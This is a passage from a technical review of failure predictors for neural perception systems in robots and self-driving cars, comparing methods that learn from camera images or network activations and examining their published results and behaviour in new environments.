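A predictor can also learn from the classifier's right and wrong answers. Corbière, Thome and colleagues did this with a small network called ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They wanted to fix a weakness in the usual confidence score, the probability of the category the classifier chose. That is always the largest probability, so it tends to be high even for wrong answers.

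ConfidNet instead estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If a classifier is shown a pedestrian and assigns 0.70 to "cyclist", 0.25 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car", the usual confidence is 0.70, but the true class probability is 0.25. With K categories, a true class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. Between those values, the answer could be right or wrong. In this example K is 3, and 0.25 is below 1/3, so the answer must be wrong.

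The correct category is unknown during use, so ConfidNet estimates the true class probability from the activations just before the classifier's final layer. It passes them through five layers of its own and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the true class probability, with the classifier frozen so that its answers stay the same. In a second phase, the researchers adjusted a copy of the classifier's earlier layers to suit the new task. For segmentation, ConfidNet makes an estimate for every pixel, and the researchers tested this on road scenes.

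Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet beat the usual confidence score, Monte Carlo dropout and a nearest-neighbour method on every dataset, most clearly with small networks. A longer version of the work, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), adds that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it.

ConfidNet, like the depth-error predictor trained on its network's own training images, has too few mistakes to learn from. Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier, for instance, was wrong on 0.02% of its training images but 3.27% of new ones. Learning to predict the true class probability partly compensates, because that probability differs between easy and difficult images even when the classifier gets both right.

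### Scoring whole frames

ConfidNet rates an answer, so it has nothing to rate when a detector misses an object. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicts the quality of all the detections in a frame together, measured by mean average precision (mAP). This is the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of object, averaged across categories. Missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes all lower it.

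A small network estimated the probability that a frame's mAP was below a threshold, using the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the backbone's last layer. The tests used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with two sizes of backbone. On new images from the datasets used for training, KITTI and the American driving dataset BDD, the network's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The average confidence of the detections had an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.67.

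The number of confident detections, an even simpler output measure, predicted failure better than the published comparison suggests. Rahman and colleagues tested it as a warning sign because they expected crowded scenes to be difficult. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.13 with the small backbone and 0.11 with the large one. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that fewer detections signaled trouble. Reversing the ranking would give 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for the activations. On BDD, the reversed count would reach only about 0.63, well below the activations' 0.80 to 0.82. The case for reading activations therefore rests mainly on BDD, the more varied dataset.

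The predictor's warnings also look weaker than its AUROC. Within each dataset, the predictor raised an alarm on only 52–66% of the frames with low mAP.

### Ten frames and five bands of quality

A detector's mAP can jump between two nearly identical frames, which causes needless alarms. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, reduced this problem by predicting the mAP over ten consecutive frames. They also used several backbone layers instead of one. The predictor works in four steps:

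1. For each frame and layer, it averages all the feature maps into one, which shows where in the image the layer responded strongly.
2. It stacks the ten maps from each layer, one per frame.
3. It passes the first layer's stack through a filter that shrinks it to the size of the next layer's stack, joins the two, and carries on in this way to the last layer. The researchers call this a cascade.
4. It averages the result over the image and assigns the ten frames to one of five bands of mAP, each 0.2 wide.

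The bands have an order, so the network learns to make a series of yes/no predictions, such as whether the mAP is above 0.2 or above 0.4. An mAP below 0.4 triggers an alarm.

The detector, the predictor and the final test each used different data. For example, the researchers trained a detector on BDD, ran it on video from the Waymo driving dataset to collect errors for the predictor, and tested both on KITTI. The predictor therefore learned from the many mistakes that a detector makes on unfamiliar roads. A Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI had an mAP of 66% on other KITTI images but 45% on BDD.

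The table gives the average error for Faster R-CNN, where an error of 1 means one band too high or too low. One of the two alternatives used only the last layer, and the other used hand-made features of the output, such as the confidence, size and overlap of the boxes.

| Detector data | Predictor data | Test data | Cascade | Last layer | Output features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 0.181 | 0.375 | 0.409 |
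| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 0.241 | 0.316 | 0.446 |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 0.302 | 0.317 | 0.538 |
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 0.346 | 0.378 | 0.574 |

The cascade had the lowest error in every test, but its lead over the last-layer version ranged from 52% in the first row to 5% in the third. Both small leads came in tests on Waymo. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the result on KITTI was good because the BDD and Waymo recordings are varied. The last-layer version also discarded the position of each response in the image, so the extra layers may not account for the whole difference.

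For the yes/no alarm, the cascade's AUROC was 0.87–0.93 with Faster R-CNN and 0.86–0.92 with a second detector, RetinaNet. The last layer alone scored 0.56–0.75. Some of the published numbers can't be right. In the BDD–KITTI–Waymo test with Faster R-CNN, the cascade reportedly caught 95% of the bad windows at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. That would make its AUROC at least 0.89, but the published value is 0.873. The output features also have the same four scores with both detectors, except that two of the scores are swapped between settings. Two different detectors are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The cascade's lead over the last layer is too large for the first discrepancy to explain, but its lead over the output features is less certain.

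The predictor took 3.3 ms, compared with 28 ms for the detector, so it would be fast enough for many robots. Its main drawback is its lack of detail. If the detector misses a pedestrian in two frames out of ten, the mAP of the whole window may barely change.

### Pruning the activations

Most activations in a layer are weak and may add more noise than information. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues therefore tested a technique from novelty detection that prunes the weakest activations by setting them to zero. They pruned the lowest 70–90% of the last layer's activations and trained a second network, ResNet-18, to recognise frames where the single-pass detector FCOS had an mAP below 0.5. The table shows their results with the best pruning level for each dataset.

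| Dataset | Activations | AUROC | Error frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | All | 0.779 | 24% |
| BDD | Lowest 75% removed | 0.810 | 11% |
| KITTI | All | 0.807 | 37% |
| KITTI | Lowest 90% removed | 0.841 | 49% |

The AUROC improvement on BDD is fairly solid, because all five pruning levels scored between 0.797 and 0.810. Missed errors dropped only when 75% of the activations were removed. Removing 70% or 80% left the share of missed errors at 23–24%, about the same as without pruning. Yatbaz and colleagues evidently chose the 75% level from these same results, which makes the 11% look better than it would on new data. On KITTI, the published shares are consistent with a test set of 98 error frames, of which the predictor missed 36 without pruning and 48 with it.

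Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues broadened their comparison in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They added two more detectors, as well as the pooled statistics from the first study by Rahman and colleagues and a version of the cascade that used one frame instead of ten. The table gives the AUROC when training and test images came from the same dataset.

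| Dataset and detector | Pooled statistics | All activations | Pruned activations | One-frame cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, FCOS | 0.837 | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.692 |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.825 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.697 |
| BDD, YOLOv8 | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.818 | – |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.762 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.741 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.920 | – |

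Pruning helped in all six cases, but the much simpler pooled statistics did better in three. The pooled statistics also took 8 ms to prepare, compared with 75 ms for the pruned maps. The one-frame cascade came last wherever the researchers tested it, so a cascade of several layers is evidently not enough by itself, and the original's success may have depended on its ten-frame window.

Yatbaz and colleagues also varied the definition of an error. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, the pruned version's AUROC was 0.95 when an error meant an mAP below 0.4, but 0.64 when it meant an mAP below 0.7. This difference is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table, so the definition of an error can affect the AUROC more than the choice of method does.

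### Early or late layers

A frame can meet an mAP threshold even when the detector makes a dangerous mistake. In one frame from the 2024 comparison, the detector missed a cyclist whom the car could have hit, but it found enough other objects for the frame to count as correct. Later predictors mostly use a stricter label that counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any object.

In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) used this label for detectors that work from laser scans. These detectors convert the scan into an image-like grid, then process it much as a camera network would. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser points, and the researchers suspected that the last layer retains too little information about them. They compared the AUROC of predictors that used different layers of two detectors,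 one tested on KITTI and the other on nuScenes, a dataset of city drives.

| Input to the predictor | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 |
| Pooled statistics of the last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 |

The earlier layers were better on both datasets, and adding the last layer to them did not help. The middle layer is the most practical choice, since a predictor using it took 2 ms on a graphics processor, compared with 11 ms for the more detailed grid. The pooled statistics did badly here, although they had done well with cameras. Fewer than 1% of the last layer's activations were above zero, which may leave too little for an average to summarise and also makes pruning pointless.

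Counting every missed object also has a disadvantage, because a car far behind the robot rarely matters. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) counted only missed objects inside an ellipse 50 m long and 20 m wide around the self-driving car. They tried changing only the training labels, and also tried removing the laser points outside the ellipse. Changing the labels worked better on KITTI (AUROC 0.83 against 0.74), while removing the points worked better on nuScenes (0.81 against 0.77). Removing the points requires running a second copy of the detector's backbone, so changing only the labels is probably the better starting point.

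### Letting the predictor choose its layers

The best layer may vary between datasets, or even between images. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trained a predictor to weight the layers itself, using Layer Feature Attention. The method averages each feature map over the image, which turns each of the backbone's four stages into a list of numbers. A learned transformation makes the four lists the same length, and a learned code marks which stage each list came from. The predictor then adds a fifth list, the summary, which starts out the same for every image.

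Attention updates the summary with information from the other lists. The network computes a "query" from the summary and a "key" from each list, multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and divides the scores by the square root of the query's length. A softmax turns the scaled scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scaled scores for the four stages were 0, 2, 1 and 1, their weights would be about 7%, 53%, 20% and 20%, ignoring the summary's own share. The network mixes the lists in these proportions, and its final layers turn the updated summary into a probability that the detector missed something.

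On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the second stage received half of the weight, and on BDD the third stage received 67%. The first stage received almost none in either case. The last layer is therefore not the best one to use with cameras, as was also found with lasers, but the earliest features do not seem to help with cameras.

The table compares the method with a predictor that uses only the last layer. DETR is a detector built on the same kind of attention.

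| Dataset and detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, attention | Errors missed, last layer | Errors missed, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |
| BDD, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |

Attention had the best AUROC in every row. But with DETR on KITTI, it missed 21% of the error frames, more than three times as many as the last layer. This can happen because AUROC covers all possible warning thresholds, while a robot has to use one. The attention-based predictor ranked the frames better, but its threshold was too strict. If the published F1 scores (0.88 for attention, 0.95 for the last layer) refer to error frames, 98% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96% for the last layer. For a car, that two-point gain in precision doesn't make up for the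 15-point loss in recall. A lower threshold might fix this, but it would have to be chosen on separate data.

A low miss rate can also be misleading. On BDD with Faster R-CNN, attention missed only 3% of errors, but its AUROC was 0.716. A predictor that ranks frames this poorly can catch nearly every error only by also flagging many good frames. A fair comparison would fix either the recall or the false-alarm rate and report the other.

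Keser and Knoll also replaced attention with a plain average of the four stages, which had an AUROC of 0.820 on KITTI with Faster R-CNN. The AUROC was 0.793 with the last layer alone and 0.842 with attention, so slightly more than half of the gain came with using several stages and the rest with attention. This split is approximate because the last-layer predictor also had a different design, with 11.2 million parameters instead of 1.8 million. Attention reduced the share of missed errors from 28% to 20% with no change in F1, so it must also have given more false warnings.

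### Following activations over time

Many detection failures develop over several frames, for example as a parked van gradually hides a pedestrian. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether the recent history of the activations helps predict missed objects in laser scans. For each feature map, TRIM records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network processes these numbers for the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

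On nuScenes, the history raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 82% to 76%. The comparison is unusually clean because the two versions differed only in the number of frames, but the result is still far from usable. The test set had 918 error frames and 5,101 good ones, so catching 95% of the errors would produce about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones. That means 18% of the warnings would be correct, compared with 15% if the system warned on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe TRIM as a low-compute source of evidence to combine with others, not as a stand-alone alarm.

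The detector's confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.44. This is below chance, probably because crowded frames have both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence. A novelty detector that compared the activations with those of correctly processed training frames reached 0.62. Learning from recorded errors raised this to 0.68 with the same activations and no history.

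The best version of TRIM again used early and middle layers. Adding a later one lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. With all three layers, TRIM predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones (0.687 against 0.692). An object that the detector misses now is often still missed 1.5 seconds later, so a model that recognizes current errors will also predict many later ones. The test did not measure whether TRIM can give a warning before a new error begins.

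The 2024 study's AUROC of 0.93 came from the same dataset and type of detector, but that study used full feature maps instead of five statistics and counted missed objects in every direction. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the lost detail and how much from the different task.

### Comparing a detector with a second network

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's activations with those of a general-purpose vision network. Its system, KGFP, takes feature maps from the YOLOv8 detector and a description of the same image from DINO, a network trained on many unlabelled images. Two trained encoders turn each into a list of 64 numbers, and KGFP measures the angle between the lists. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 finds every person in the image and large when it misses someone.

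KGFP raises an alarm when its two 64-number vectors are close to perpendicular, as two random vectors of that length almost always are. An unfamiliar image that scrambles either vector should therefore trigger the alarm by default, whereas an ordinary classifier might return any answer.

The tests used everyday photographs from the COCO collection, not only road scenes. KGFP had an AUROC of 0.93 on new photographs. Three novelty detectors that used YOLOv8's activations scored 0.53 to 0.54, hardly better than chance, because most missed people were in ordinary images. With KGFP set to a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images KGFP rejected, so it is unclear how often a robot would be left without a usable result.

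The angle itself contributed little. When an ordinary classifier compared the two lists instead, YOLOv8 still found 83.7% of the people in the accepted images. Nobody trained a predictor on YOLOv8's activations alone with the same labels. That would be the most useful test, because it would show whether DINO helps enough to justify running a second large network on every image, as KGFP must. The researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

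### Other robots and other tasks

Almost all of these predictors monitor object detectors on cars, and none of the studies tested depth estimation, visual odometry or SLAM. The same method should work for any perception system built on a neural network. An engineer records the network's activations and errors on data it was not trained on, then trains a small model to predict the errors from the activations. The new predictors should also be fast, since most of the existing ones take a few milliseconds or less.

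A depth network's variance output and DROID-SLAM's match confidences are also computed from internal features, but they are trained with the rest of the network on the same data. A separate predictor can be trained on mistakes the network makes later, including those in a new building. This might correct the variance output's overconfidence in unfamiliar scenes, but it has not been tested.

These predictors would need different labels to work on an indoor robot. Most of them warn about a whole frame, but the robot needs a map of risky spots like IVOA's. Pooled statistics cannot provide one because they discard all positions. The segmentation version of ConfidNet makes a prediction for every pixel, and the same design could estimate depth errors. Labels based on missed cars and people would also leave out many of the obstacles the robot has to avoid.

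The choice of layer transfers least well. It differed between KITTI and BDD even with the same type of detector, so a new robot would need its own test. Updating the perception network is also a bigger problem for predictors that read its activations than for image-based ones. If engineers retrain the network from scratch, a feature map that used to respond to wheels may respond to something else, making the old predictor useless even if the network makes the same mistakes as before.

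## Camera image or network activations: what the comparisons show

When the perception system is a neural network, a failure predictor can use either the camera image or the activations the network computes from it. Very few researchers have tried both on the same network with the same error labels, so the choice still rests partly on practical arguments.

### The case for each signal

An image-based predictor can monitor systems that have no activations, such as ORB-SLAM. It also works when a supplier provides a network without access to its inner layers, a case Kuhn (2022) considers in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*.

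The camera image is also available before the network's activations. IV-SLAM depends on this when it decides where to pick features. With GA-Net, the failure predictor was probably several times faster than the depth network, so a robot that ran both at once would get the warning well before the depth map.

Activations take almost no extra computation to obtain, and the perception network has already turned pixels into useful features, so the predictor can be small. Layer Feature Attention had 1.8 million parameters, whereas AlexNet, the basis of the forest drone's predictor, has about 60 million. But compact image networks have narrowed this gap. MobileNetV2, which IV-SLAM uses, has about 3.4 million.

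Activations also reflect how one particular network responds to a scene. Ferreira and colleagues note that networks trained on the same data can behave differently on new images, and argue that a monitor that ignores the network will struggle to anticipate its failures. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two detectors that missed different cars in the same images. More than 28% of the objects missed by each of two detectors were neither heavily hidden, nor cut off by the edge of the image, nor far away, nor small, so a list of the usual causes would not have covered them.

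This objection is strong against general checks of image quality or novelty, but weaker against image-based failure predictors, which learn from the errors of a specific system. For instance, the two IVOA predictors made different predictions about a blank wall because their stereo systems produced different results for it.

Yatbaz and colleagues write in their survey that a monitor that uses only the input cannot detect a model's internal faults. This is certainly true when the network changes but the image doesn't, for example when a memory error corrupts the network's weights. After a planned update to the network, both kinds of predictor need refitting.

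### Why activations can help only when data is limited

Write x for the image, g for the part of the network that computes the activations, and h for a predictor that reads them. The predicted risk is

h(a) = h(g(x)).

The right-hand side depends only on x, so every activation-based predictor is also a function of the image. An image-based model with enough flexibility and unlimited training data could learn this function, or a better one if it exists. The best possible image-based predictor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation-based one. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

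I(e; g(x)) ≤ I(e; x),

where e is the error and I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The argument assumes that the predictor receives everything the network receives, which is often false. The forest drone's predictor shrank each frame to 227 × 227 pixels. IVOA's predictor used only the left camera, so it could not have detected a raindrop on the right lens. If a stereo network processes both images at full resolution, its activations can contain evidence that these predictors would not receive.

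It also assumes unlimited data, but perception errors are usually scarce. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians whenever its response to legs falls below a certain level. A predictor that receives this response has to learn one threshold, which might take a few dozen examples. An image-based predictor has to learn both to recognise legs and how strongly this detector responds to them. A pretrained image network helps it recognise legs, but doesn't help it learn the detector's response.

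Input size also matters. A 227 × 227-pixel colour image contains about 155,000 numbers, while taking the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in ResNet-50's last stage gives 6,144. The test set in the KITTI test of pruned activations had only about 98 error frames. With so few examples, a model with 155,000 inputs can easily learn coincidental patterns.

Pooling reduces the amount of data but discards some of the evidence. A 10 × 10 feature map with one value of 5 and 99 zeros has a mean of 0.05, the same as a map with 0.05 everywhere, although their maximums differ. None of the three statistics changes if the strong response moves from the road to the pavement, yet its location could determine whether the robot's path is safe.

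The perception network may also have discarded the evidence needed to predict a failure. A predictor that extracts its own features from the camera image might still recognise a pedestrian who triggers no response in any of the network's layers.

### A direct comparison on segmentation

Kuhn's thesis at the Technical University of Munich comes closest to a controlled test. The perception system was DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network with an encoder that turns the image into feature maps and a decoder that uses them to assign a category to each pixel. Kuhn extended it to process four consecutive frames, then trained failure predictors with the same architecture to mark each pixel's category as right or wrong.

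One predictor started from the images and learned its own encoder. The other reused the segmentation network's encoder, so it worked from that network's activations and learned only a new decoder. Both learned from the same errors.

The tests used DAVID, a set of 28 simulated city drives with 10,767 frames, and Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. With DAVID, Kuhn trained the segmentation network on 11 drives and the predictors on another 11. Cityscapes had only 2,975 training images, so Kuhn used them to train both. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) and includes an ensemble of five segmentation networks for comparison.

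| Source of the warning | DAVID | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 44.2% | 53.8% |
| One image, own encoder | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| Four images, own encoder | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| Four images, shared encoder (activations) | 60.6% | 76.1% |

Using activations instead of images raised the score by a useful 3.6 points on DAVID and 4.6 on Cityscapes. But the single-image predictor already beat the ensemble by 11 points on DAVID and 13.5 on Cityscapes, so learning from recorded errors mattered much more here than the choice between image and activations.

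Kuhn attributes the higher scores on Cityscapes to the larger number of errors available for training. AUPR also tends to be higher when errors are more common, and the segmentation network was less accurate on Cityscapes.

The gain from activations also has two possible explanations: access to the activations of the network that makes the errors, or the extra training the shared encoder received. The shared encoder had learned from category labels made by humans or a simulator, which the separate encoder never received, and on DAVID it had also learned from 11 additional drives. An encoder that can already distinguish a kerb from a road would help predict the errors of any segmentation network.

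A third predictor could separate the two effects. It would reuse the encoder of another DeepLabV3+, trained on the same images and labels but from different random initial weights. If it did as well as the predictor with the shared encoder, the benefit would come from general features of street scenes that both encoders had learned. If it did worse, the original network's activations would contain information specific to that network's mistakes.

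Kuhn also tested the shared-encoder design on single images from A2D2, a dataset of German road scenes with more than 40,000 labelled images. The design's AUPR was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for an ensemble and 0.37 for Monte Carlo dropout. The predictor's features came from the segmentation network's encoder, so the result is better evidence for activation-based prediction than for image-based prediction, although the thesis describes them as visual features from the input.

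### Near-comparisons on object detection

Yang and colleagues achieved the strongest result from images alone for object detectors. They trained a predictor based on MobileNet to draw a box around every car that the SSD detector missed. The predictor used none of SSD's activations or outputs when making a prediction. On KITTI, it found 88% of the missed cars, and 82% of its boxes were correct.

These numbers show that an image-based predictor can locate missed objects, which pooled activations cannot do. They are weaker evidence that the predictor had learned SSD's particular flaws, because SSD had been trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, while the predictor had been trained on KITTI's street scenes. The predictor may have found the missed cars partly because it was better at detecting cars in those scenes. Retraining SSD on the same KITTI images would have shown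 how much of the predictor's advantage remained.

The precision figure is also optimistic. Yang and colleagues used only the 5,184 images in which SSD had missed at least one car, so the test could not count false alarms on images where SSD had found every car. They also split the images at random, which may have put scenes from the same drive in both the training and test sets.

Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021), in *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, compared image features with features of a detector's output. They trained small models to predict the detector's F1 score, precision and recall from 11 numbers per image. Eight described the output, such as the average confidence and the number of boxes, and three described the image. The output features were generally more closely correlated with the detector's performance.

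The comparison was lopsided because none of the three image features (variety of colours, image size and number of corners) could reveal a cyclist half hidden behind a van. The study also used features of the detector's output, which are different from activations, so it does not show which of the two signals, image or activations, is better. It does support the point about limited data, since a model with the hand-made features usually beat one with the detector's full output, and removing two more features helped when training images were scarce.

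Yatbaz and colleagues later compared these 11 features with activations, using the same detectors, images and error labels for both. The AUROC figures below are for detecting frames with an mAP below 0.5.

| Dataset and detector | Hand-made image and output features | Pooled activations |
|---|---|---|
| BDD, FCOS | 0.663 | 0.837 |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.666 | 0.825 |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.605 | 0.832 |
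| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.572 | 0.840 |

Activations outperformed the hand-made features by 0.16 to 0.27 and took 8 ms per image to prepare, compared with 204 ms. This is good evidence against summarising an image with a few hand-picked numbers. But the study did not include a network trained on the raw images, which could have learned much better features.

Several better-known results don't settle whether images or activations predict failure better, because they compare only one of the two with a form of output confidence. Daftry and colleagues concluded from the forest drone study that raw sensor data is more effective than a model's uncertainty, but they did not test activations. Studies that support activations often leave out images. Corbière and colleagues, for example, did not compare ConfidNet with a predictor trained on images.

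### General-purpose models as judges

A robot can also predict failures from images by running a large pretrained vision model alongside its perception network. This needs less training data because the large model already recognises most objects. *ReAP* (2026) uses this approach to predict when a robot will fail at a task. It compares features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, with the internal features of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions.

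A monitor that averaged DINOv2's features over the image scored 0.635 on the study's accuracy measure, compared with 0.622 for the strongest competing method. Adding a small network trained on successes and failures raised the score to 0.671. In a two-dimensional plot, OpenVLA's features showed little separation between successful and failed attempts, which might suggest they are poor warning signals.

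The plot is weak evidence for that because it shows only the directions in which the features vary most, and these mainly reflect the robot's task. A trained predictor can use other directions. DINOv2's features were just as mixed in the plot, yet a monitor built on them outperformed the competing monitors. A fair test would be to train the same small network on OpenVLA's features.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could evaluate a perception system without any training on its errors. An engineer could give such a model the camera image with the detector's boxes drawn on it and ask whether anything is missing. The boxes are needed because the image alone does not show which objects the detector found. The model's answer would provide a second check on the detector, much as a second camera or a tracking program does.

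A vision-language model used to judge a detector can also make mistakes. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) tested how often GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA gave false answers when identifying objects in traffic. It used a language model to catch these errors during operation. Because the models' answers varied between runs, the study concludes that neither testing before deployment nor monitoring afterwards is enough alone. Newer models may be more reliable. The tested models did the perception themselves, so the study doesn't show how well they would judge a conventional detector, or whether they would beat a small predictor trained on that detector's errors.

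### A fairer test

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) poses the question in a useful form: does access to a network's internals still improve predictions once a strong monitor has all the relevant information available from outside? The study describes this question as underexplored. Answering it for a robot's depth network would take at least five predictors, all trained on the same images and error labels:

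- one with a general pretrained image encoder;
- one with the encoder of a second depth network, trained on the same data from a different random start;
- one with the encoder of the depth network being monitored;
- one with both the image and the monitored network's activations;
- one with only the depth map and its output confidence.

The predictors should have about the same number of trainable parameters, so that a difference in size does not explain a difference in performance. Each should be trained several times, since a gap of three or four points between single runs could be luck. The researchers should repeat the comparison with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded failures. If the information argument is right, the advantage of activations should shrink as the number of failures grows.

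The tests should cover both familiar and new places, because a signal that works well in one building may not work in another. The results for each kind of place should include recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, since AUROC alone could fail to reveal a badly chosen threshold, as it did with Layer Feature Attention.

### Combining signals

In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues describe a segmentation monitor that combines different parts of the perception pipeline, although they also say that researchers had not explored such combinations. The monitor passes the image, the network's encoded features and the finished segmentation through separate encoders, then merges the results into a map of likely errors.

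Kuhn's results suggest that combining signals can help. On A2D2, averaging the activation-based predictor's score with ensemble disagreement raised the AUPR from 0.44 to 0.48, and averaging it with dropout gave 0.47. For pedestrians, however, the ensemble alone scored 0.64 and the combination 0.61, because the weaker signal diluted the stronger one. A small model that learned how to weight the signals might avoid this. The ensemble also requires five segmentation networks, while the activation-based predictor adds only one decoder.

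Another experiment in the thesis combined camera images with signals from a self-driving car's software to predict when a human driver would have to take over. Predictions from images alone were 85.1% accurate, compared with 79.6% for the car's planned paths and 78.8% for measurements such as speed and steering angle. Averaging the three predictions raised the accuracy to 89.1%. The combination predicted more than 86% of takeovers seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. If one stretch of driving in 100 ended in a takeover, about 5% of the warnings would be correct, so the combined signal would be too unreliable to trigger a handover by itself.

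Neither experiment tested raw images together with a perception network's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues came closer by pairing YOLOv8 with DINO, but they did not test an activations-only version, so the benefit of combining the two is unknown.

### Choosing a signal

An image-based predictor is the practical choice for a geometric system or a closed commercial product. It also suits a robot that needs the warning early enough to change how it processes the image, as IV-SLAM does. If the perception system uses several cameras or frames, the predictor should receive all of them.

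Activations are the better input to start with when the vision network is accessible and few of its failures have been recorded. Kuhn's design is especially useful for a mobile robot because its new decoder maps the risky pixels. The segmentation results make the design worth trying for depth estimation too, with the size of the depth error as the training label.

An engineer can then add the output confidence that the network already computes and check whether this improves predictions on separate data. Adding a second image network takes more computation and makes most sense when the worst failures involve objects that the first network does not respond to at all.

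## How the predictors perform in new environments

A failure predictor learns from errors recorded in particular places, with a particular camera and version of the perception system. It can become unreliable if any of these changes.

If a robot trained in carpeted offices moves to a hospital with polished floors, its predictor receives images unlike any it learned from, and its risk scores for them may be meaningless. A predictor may also become unreliable because similar images start to produce different errors. For example, if a knock tilts a robot's right stereo camera, its office looks the same, but the robot misjudges distances it used to measure correctly. A software update can have the same effect.

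A novelty detector may flag the polished floor, but the familiar office contains nothing new for it to flag. An image-based predictor that uses only the left camera cannot detect the tilt either. The robot can detect this kind of change only by checking its estimates against another source, such as a second sensor.

### A good ranking with bad alarms

Even a predictor that still ranks images correctly can raise too many or too few alarms. Suppose its risk scores for successes follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for failures follow the same curve centred on 2. With an alarm threshold of 1.645, 5% of successes trigger false alarms. The table shows what happens if a new building shifts every score by one standard deviation.

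| Change in every score | False alarms | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Down by 1 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 |

The AUROC stays the same because the scores keep their order. The downward shift is more dangerous because the robot gets so few alarms that it appears to be doing well. A test in a new place should therefore include results at the old threshold as well as the AUROC.

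### How different the test environments were

The easiest tests use new runs in known conditions, as with the forest drone, IVOA and IV-SLAM. The GA-Net comparison was harder because it used a new neighbourhood in the same simulator. There, the separate predictor still caught about three-quarters of the failures but gave twice as many false alarms.

A new dataset is harder still because the streets, weather and camera can all change at once. Rahman and colleagues trained their detector on one driving dataset, trained their predictor on a second and tested on a third, and the predictor still had an AUROC of about 0.9. A new robot also changes the camera's height and motion. When Rajule and colleagues moved their SLAM alarm to a four-legged robot, the alarm's threshold no longer worked.

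### Between KITTI and BDD

In their 2024 comparison, Yatbaz and colleagues trained each predictor on one of two driving datasets, KITTI or BDD, and tested it on the other. KITTI comes from Karlsruhe, Germany, and BDD from several parts of the United States. The table gives the AUROC, with the datasets labelled as in the paper.

| Training and test data | Detector | Pooled statistics | All activations | Pruned activations | One-frame cascade |
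|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, then KITTI | FCOS | 0.614 | 0.361 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| BDD, then KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.585 | 0.483 | 0.640 | 0.332 |
| BDD, then KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.535 | – |
| KITTI, then BDD | FCOS | 0.575 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.413 |
| KITTI, then BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| KITTI, then BDD | YOLOv8 | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.516 | – |

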